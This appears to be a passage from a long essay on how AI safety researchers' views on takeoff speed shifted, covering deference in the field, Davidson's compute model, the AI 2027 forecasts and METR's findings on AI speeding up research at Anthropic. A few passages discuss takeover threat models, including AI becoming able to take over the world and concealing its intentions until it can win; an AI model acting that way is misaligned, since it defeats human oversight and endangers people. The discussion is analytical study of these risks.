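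In *What just happened?*, Ngo also complains that the field failed to say openly that some of its leaders were rationalising or lying. He blames an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and a habit of assuming good faith. His most convincing evidence is his own behaviour. While writing the history, he looked again at a post by Adam Shimi on the field's reluctance to challenge AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the field would alienate OpenAI.

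Jan Kulveit argued in reply that incentives can change what people believe as well as what they say. In his view, people who are rewarded with money or status for actions that make the world more dangerous usually come to see those actions as harmless or even helpful, and intelligent people are just better at justifying them. If Kulveit is right, conformity would be hard to detect, because someone whose beliefs had shifted would say the same thing in private as in public.

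Ngo describes Christiano's public writings as the main arguments that changed the field's outlook, and thinks Christiano was right about takeoff. He doesn't claim that people accepted the slow-takeoff view to please anyone. So although he is a severe critic of the field, he mostly credits argument for this change. His recollections need some caution, because he didn't show the series to most of the people in it before he posted it. After further evidence, he also withdrew an accusation that Amodei was unwilling to hold back the paper on scaling laws.

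### Watching how other people react

Yudkowsky made a similar charge in an October 2017 essay for MIRI, and based it on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report it as students alone, at least one student would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time.

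Each student apparently tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially safe. He thought there would be no such alarm for advanced AI, so there would never be a time when people knew they could call it imminent without seeming foolish.

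The essay was about timelines, but the same thing could happen with takeoff. A researcher who privately worries about a sudden jump might notice that none of their colleagues seem worried and conclude that a sensible person wouldn't be, while those colleagues hide the same worry for the same reason. This is easy to imagine at DeepMind in 2018, where few people discussed human-level AI at all. It is harder to believe of the safety field. Nobody warned the students in the experiment about a fire, but Yudkowsky was warning safety researchers about a fast takeoff, so anyone in the field who expected one knew that a famous person agreed with them.

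MIRI was partly responsible for how little people heard of its reasoning. During this period it decided to keep its research private by default, because it feared that publishing would help others build more powerful AI. Years later, *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* called MIRI's strategy "baffling" and wished it would put more effort into communicating with other alignment researchers. This lack of communication, like MIRI's long delay in answering Christiano, may have left newcomers hearing mostly one side, without anyone pressuring them to agree with it.

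### Signs of deference

A few people wrote most of the influential texts on gradual takeoff. Christiano wrote the best known, and followed it in 2019 with a description of how AI could cause a catastrophe gradually. Ngo's impression is that the researcher Carl Shulman had some similar ideas about alignment but didn't explain them publicly until much later, and that Amodei also published little about his views. This left Christiano, Grace's group and Hanson as the main public sources.

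These three argued on somewhat different grounds. They weren't fully independent, since Grace and Christiano had been discussing the subject since at least 2014, but their agreement is stronger evidence than one person's opinion repeated three times. A short list of authors is also poor evidence of deference, because a few people write most of the important arguments in any small field. Whether readers deferred depends on whether they checked those arguments.

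Some seem to have deferred, at least on neighbouring questions. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, wrote that the approach in Christiano's 2016 essay of the same name had become more or less standard "even if people forgot the original arguments". Deference could explain this, though people also forget arguments they once followed carefully. A commenter on Ngo's series said that much of what they had written in the 2010s was "literally me parrotting other people", but didn't say whom they had copied or whether any of it was about takeoff.

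Karnofsky is the clearest example of an influential person deferring to others. He first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007, but Open Philanthropy didn't make its first grant for AI safety until 2015. He later recalled that MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements from relevant experts had been "the most important data point about it". He also had his own objection, that advanced AI might be a tool rather than an agent with goals. According to Ngo, Karnofsky changed his mind after prestigious people, including some machine-learning researchers, praised *Superintelligence*. Deference to prestige therefore helped draw attention to the most thorough published case for a fast takeoff, but it would have favoured whichever view respected people endorsed at the time.

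### Arguments in private documents

Much of the discussion took place where most people in the field couldn't read it. Amodei never released his long document on scaling. In September 2021 Ngo wrote up his side of a debate with Yudkowsky in a Google Doc, and others commented on it. The debate was on private channels that MIRI had set up, and Christiano, Cotra, Karnofsky and Shah later joined. MIRI eventually published the transcripts almost unedited, including the document, which appeared as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*.

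People with access to such documents had less need to defer than almost anyone else in the field, because they could question a claim line by line and watch its author try to defend it. Everyone else might learn only which side a respected participant took. If 20 people read a document and are persuaded, and 180 others adopt their conclusion without reading it, an outsider sees 200 researchers who agree, even though at most 20 of them have judged the argument.

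MIRI published the transcripts, so other researchers could check the arguments themselves. But the transcripts came out in late 2021, after many people had already formed a view. They are also very long, so a busy researcher might still have preferred to ask a colleague which side had won.

Researchers who weren't gradualists also held private discussions. A former research associate at MIRI, who joined when it was still called the Singularity Institute, remembers hoping to do mathematics and finding "many email discussions about saving the world". There were so many that the associate felt overwhelmed and left the programme later that year.

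### What dissent cost

If researchers expected a slow takeoff because they would have suffered for disagreeing, some of those who did disagree should have suffered. Several people have reported suffering for unpopular opinions, but those opinions were on other subjects.

Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that a research organisation called Resolution withdrew a job offer after he had signed it, because his publicly expressed political opinions might make it harder to hire other researchers. An effective altruist who disagreed with most of the movement about slowing down AI complained that such disagreements often set off a strong backlash, and thought slowing AI had become a "sacred" value.

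Social pressure could also keep people believing that AI is dangerous. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he told people this, they asked whether he was more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the other 1%. They may have been right about what he should do, but they didn't address his reasons for optimism.

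The evidence is mixed for employees of AI companies, who had the most to lose. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's oversight bodies in October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff. They said that colleagues were now afraid to speak, but that until then employees could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly". This suggests that an OpenAI employee who expected a fast takeoff could usually have said so to colleagues, although Korbak, Wang and Balesni mostly worked there after the gradual view had spread. Their account is compatible with Ngo's complaint, which is mostly about what people were willing to say in public.

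People who openly expected a fast takeoff seem to have done fairly well. MIRI's funding from Open Philanthropy grew while the gradual view was spreading, and OpenAI hired Kokotajlo even though he had published an argument against relying on economic growth as a warning.

Kulveit pointed out that people mainly notice dissenters who already have some status, so these examples may be unrepresentative. A junior researcher who didn't get a job after raising the possibility of a sudden takeoff in the interview would leave no public trace. Still, many people have written bitterly about the field's faults without mentioning a penalty for believing in fast takeoff, which would be surprising if such penalties were common.

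### The same charge against the fast-takeoff view

People who held the older view, that takeoff would be fast, could be accused of deference at least as easily. That view also had few authors, and one of them, Yudkowsky, had founded the community where many of its supporters met. A LessWrong commenter once told him that most readers, except perhaps "recurring characters like Paul Christiano", concluded from his posts that they should keep quiet even if they thought they had a solution to alignment, because they weren't Yudkowsky. Another user replied that this was unfortunately true.

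In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel published an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that warned against deferring too much to Yudkowsky about AI risk. He suggested giving Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had long thought about the subject. He noted that in 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's confidence, in the debate with Hanson, that AI would leap ahead suddenly in one place and need little computing power, but listed this among the more disputable examples.

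Readers objected that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the earliest of these forecasts and had long since abandoned the views behind them. They also thought it unfair to list his mistakes without his successes, such as taking the dangers of AI seriously long before most people did, or to judge his record without comparing it with anyone else's. Garfinkel had himself described the examples as cherry-picked. Readers also made the broader complaint that people should judge arguments, not track records. Garfinkel replied that many readers will defer to someone no matter what they are told, so they need to know how reliable that person has been.

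The objections weaken the essay's judgment of Yudkowsky much more than its warning about deference. Someone who believed in a fast takeoff mainly because Yudkowsky did should have cared that he had made confident mistakes about similar subjects. The reasoning becomes circular, though, if people decide that he was wrong about takeoff because most researchers now disagree with him, and then dismiss his arguments about takeoff because of his poor record. The nanotechnology forecast avoids this problem because its date, 2010, has passed, so people can check it without relying on the consensus.

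Wei Dai, an early and influential contributor to LessWrong, disputed Ngo's picture of a clear-sighted early community. MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher, and Dai thought this was a strategic error as serious as those Ngo blamed on others. He recalled criticising the plan when most of LessWrong supported it. He wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been paying for an attempt to carry out that plan.

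Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated it around 2013 and, as far as he could remember or find, had not clearly retracted it until much later. He also said that someone who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 had told him it was recruiting for a serious push to build human-level AI. Ngo's better answer was that the plan would have failed gracefully, because MIRI had to understand the theory first and would never reach the dangerous part if it didn't manage that.

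This may excuse the plan, but it doesn't show that LessWrong's users supported it for good reasons. The plan made most sense if a small team could leap ahead of the rest of the world, so people who backed it because they trusted MIRI probably accepted a fast takeoff on trust too. Ngo concedes that the early community often treated informal, abstract arguments about AI risk as far more decisive than they were. A researcher who gave up the fast-takeoff view in 2018 may have been thinking independently for the first time, or may have begun to trust Christiano instead of Yudkowsky.

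### What each explanation predicts

If Christiano's essay persuaded someone, they should be able to give its main reasons and say which is weakest, and they should share some of his doubts. People who only deferred to him are more likely to remember his conclusion without the doubts. They may also not know what he meant by "slow". Someone who thinks he predicted decades of leisurely progress can't have followed the essay closely.

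Deference also predicts that followers will move when the person they trust moves. Suppose Christiano raises his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 45% and gives no reason. Readers who rely on his published arguments stay at 30%, and those who rely on him go to 45%. If the average among his readers rises to 39%, then

(39 − 30) / (45 − 30) = 60%

of them were deferring. Christiano really did raise his probability by about this much after he published the essay, but nobody seems to have measured whether his readers followed. The result would be an upper estimate in any case, because it is reasonable for someone who has checked an argument to lose a little confidence in it when its author does.

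If researchers were conforming, they would say different things anonymously than under their own names, and they would speak differently once they had nothing to lose. After leaving OpenAI, Ngo did speak differently in his criticism of AI companies, but neither he nor Kokotajlo, who also left, seems to have revealed a different view of takeoff. Two cases can't rule out conformity among less prominent researchers, but a survey could if it asked the same people about takeoff twice, once by name and once anonymously. As far as is known, nobody ran such a survey while the gradual view was spreading.

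## What does the return of intelligence-explosion views since 2023 show?

Since 2023 many AI safety researchers have again taken the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. *What just happened?* reports that they include Christiano, who has said so in talks and writing that are not public. The timing of these changes of mind should help show whether people had expected gradual progress because of the evidence, and so changed their minds when new evidence came in, or had followed fashion and changed their minds when it did.

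### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft called *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* on 23 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. The finished report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), explains his estimate that AI would take three years to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them.

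Davidson estimated the gap between AI able to do 20% of tasks and AI able to do all of them. He measured it in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. How quickly developers close the gap depends on how fast algorithms improve, chips get cheaper and spending grows.

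| Version of the calculation | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, with people doing all the research | 8 years |
| Fuller model of investment, with people doing all the research | 12 years |
| The same model, with AI automating research as it improves | 5 years |
| Median of many simulations with uncertain inputs | 3 years |

The fall from 12 years to 5 comes from AI speeding up the work that improves AI. In 80% of simulations, the result was between 0.8 and 12.5 years. He expected superintelligence so soon afterwards because he thought AI would multiply the effort going into better algorithms more than tenfold.

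None of this involves a jump. Davidson assumed that AI's abilities improve continuously as researchers work on the algorithms, so his model isn't evidence that progress will be continuous. But three years would leave little time for Christiano's four-year doubling, unless growth had sped up before AI could do 20% of tasks or businesses took years to start using the most capable systems.

### A loop that needs no new chips

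In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that automated researchers could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford that Davidson had joined, published papers on whether such a process could sustain itself without additional hardware.

The answer depends on a number called *r*. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles *r* times. If *R* is the total effort and *S* is the efficiency, then *S* grows in proportion to *R*^*r*. Once AI does all the research, a company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so

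*dR/dt* ∝ *S* ∝ *R*^*r*.

Yudkowsky's 2008 equation, *dy/dt = my*, is the case where *r* = 1. In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 10 months |
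| 1 | the same | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 6 years |

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates until it nears some physical limit, and if it is below 1, progress slows unless companies add more chips. Researchers can estimate *r* from how much effort past improvements took. This is an advance on the 2008 debate, in which neither side had a quantity to measure. But the formula leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If they have to wait for experiments, doubling the number of AI researchers won't double the research.

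### *AI 2027* and its corrections

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which a company called OpenBrain automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence within months. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced the forecasting model behind the story.

The new model, explained in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has three stages. AI first learns to do all of a company's coding. It then acquires what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn the right lessons from experiments. Once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, AI improves itself without human help. Whether this last stage is explosive depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

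In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if better research taste were the only cause of the speedup. But the doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and a growing supply of chips can produce a quick takeoff even when they don't. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

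The project also corrected its dates. With the forecasters' median inputs, the arrival of AI able to outperform a company's best programmers moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point. The old model had not accounted for diminishing returns to software research, and it contained a bug. The forecasters said that fixing the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

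Timelines soon began to shorten. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In a later update, the project judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It also began to allow for the time needed to train each new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. It therefore expected a somewhat slower takeoff, even though its timelines had become shorter.

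These changes are what one would expect from people responding to arguments and data, but they also show how little the data constrain the forecasts. A mistake in a formula moved the predicted date by years, and Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with eight parameters instead of 33, and in most of its simulations AI still became at least a thousand times more efficient by 2035.

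### What researchers had measured

Davidson and Aschenbrenner made their forecasts before anyone had good measurements of AI doing long pieces of work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published the best-known measurements in March 2025. It timed skilled people on software tasks and found each AI's time horizon, the length of task it could complete in half its attempts. The length is the time a person needs, so an AI with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these tasks are tidier than most real jobs.

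The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models could finish tasks that take a person a working week. The horizon's growth had therefore risen from about 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. Tenfold increases in the horizon also aren't all equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people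 from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

An intelligence explosion would start with faster doubling, but faster doubling could also have other causes. In December 2025, Kokotajlo pointed out that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024 and couldn't keep expanding it at that rate. He therefore expected the trend to slow, but it did not over the following year.

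More direct evidence came in November 2026, after METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reading internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

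METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Outsiders who accept the conclusion are partly deferring to METR, although METR had seen the data and took a position that others could challenge.

### From twice as fast to an explosion

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had not seen the redacted material, argued that a doubling was more dramatic than it sounded. Her reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) goes roughly as follows.

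1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power. If each used to supply half the progress, and computing power is growing no faster than before, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2).
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much work.
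3. The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the real figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as productive, although people often overestimate how much AI helps them. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year.

This is close to the sequence Christiano suggested in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, in which the next doubling of research speed takes six months and the one after that takes three. If METR is right, that sequence may have begun.

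But Cotra's assumptions also give a reason for doubt. If a ninefold increase in work only doubles the pace of progress, limited computing power is already slowing research. For the pace to double again, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast as they did originally, which would take 7² = 49 times the original amount of work. Kokotajlo estimated in mid-2026 that the productivity AI adds to coding was doubling every five months. If all research followed the same trend, going from 9 to 49 would take about 13 months, even if ideas did not become harder to find. That would be extraordinarily fast, but more than twice as long as Christiano's six months.

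Research taste may be an even tighter limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covered tasks that call for judgment. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on research tasks with checkable answers. Evidence that AI has doubled the pace of well-defined work therefore doesn't yet show that it can take over choosing what to work on.

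### Did people abandon the gradual view?

Most of the revived forecasts keep the central gradualist claim, that each AI will be only a modest step beyond the last. The main change is in the expected speed. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, even people who took an intelligence explosion seriously objected to what they saw as the book's assumption of a sudden leap.

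A forum discussion, *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, collects several of these reviews. Will MacAskill wrote that "sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely", but he cited Forethought's work and thought AI might still go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years. Alexander believed Yudkowsky and Soares pictured a single AI that "wakes up" and becomes dangerous before anyone notices, and said he didn't understand why, even after arguing with them. He had helped write *AI 2027*, so he wasn't rejecting the idea because it sounded too dramatic.

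Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't need a leap in ability. However smoothly AI improves, at some point it goes from being unable to take over the world to being able to, and people can't safely practise on a system that has passed that point. Shlegeris asked why studying slightly weaker systems wouldn't reveal the same problems. Christiano had already agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejected the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures.

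Yudkowsky's threshold is like the point at which missiles, after improving smoothly, could suddenly cross an ocean. It leaves open how much people can learn from the last safe system about the first dangerous one. They may learn very little if AI conceals its intentions until it can win. MacAskill hoped that each generation of AI would help people align the next, which requires successive generations to be similar and the AI that helps to be trustworthy.

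The revival weakened one part of the gradual view, the expectation that the wider world would see the change coming. The acceleration at Anthropic is clearest in data that include models the company hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. If AI mostly speeds up research inside the companies that build it, progress could look continuous to their employees and abrupt to everyone else. That would be closer to the older picture of an advanced project in an ordinary-looking economy, although today's projects are enormous and publicly known.

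### What the companies now say

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about preparing to slow down automated AI development. The letter states that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece 2026). According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to control the pace.

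Anthropic has since told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

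In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal makes most sense if takeoff is continuous but quick. If five generations of AI each took two months to build, a 75-day wait before each would lengthen the process from 10 months to about 22. If each generation took two years, the same waits would lengthen it by only about a tenth. If a single system could suddenly become superintelligent during its own training, the wait would come too late.

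These statements carry some weight because company leaders can see data that nobody else can. But the leaders also have a financial interest, since investors may pay more for a company whose product is about to improve itself, and Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public. Yet Anthropic's public claims had been more cautious than one would expect from a company trying to excite investors. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it reported in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while one indicator in the private version of the same report implied a factor of 1.97, which it could have rounded up to 2.

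### A new fashion?

Like the gradual view, the revival began in a small network and may have social causes. Davidson credited Carl Shulman with many of his core ideas and thanked Christiano, Cotra, Karnofsky, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky for comments. In 2026 Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, when he estimated how fast AI's contribution to coding was growing. All three then commented on Cotra's essay. These researchers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

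Some forecasters also have a stake in the forecasts. Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund named after his essays, and *What just happened?* reports that the fund recently put $400 million into easing a bottleneck in chip production. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now campaigns to delay superintelligence until 2040, and a campaign is easier to run if people think the danger is close. But Kokotajlo was warning about rapid takeoff long before the campaign, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion has good reason to try to delay it.

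It is hard to tell from the order of events whether evidence or fashion brought these views back. The main arguments came before the best measurements, as they did for the gradual view. By 2026 the evidence, the companies and many prominent researchers all pointed towards an explosion, so a newcomer could have come to expect one because of any of them.

The reaction to METR's findings at Anthropic suggests that researchers were not simply following influential people. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. Mowshowitz criticised them for being surprised, since people inside the companies had been warning for months that research was speeding up. They did not change their minds when those warnings came, and METR's staff reported a doubling only after they had examined the data themselves.
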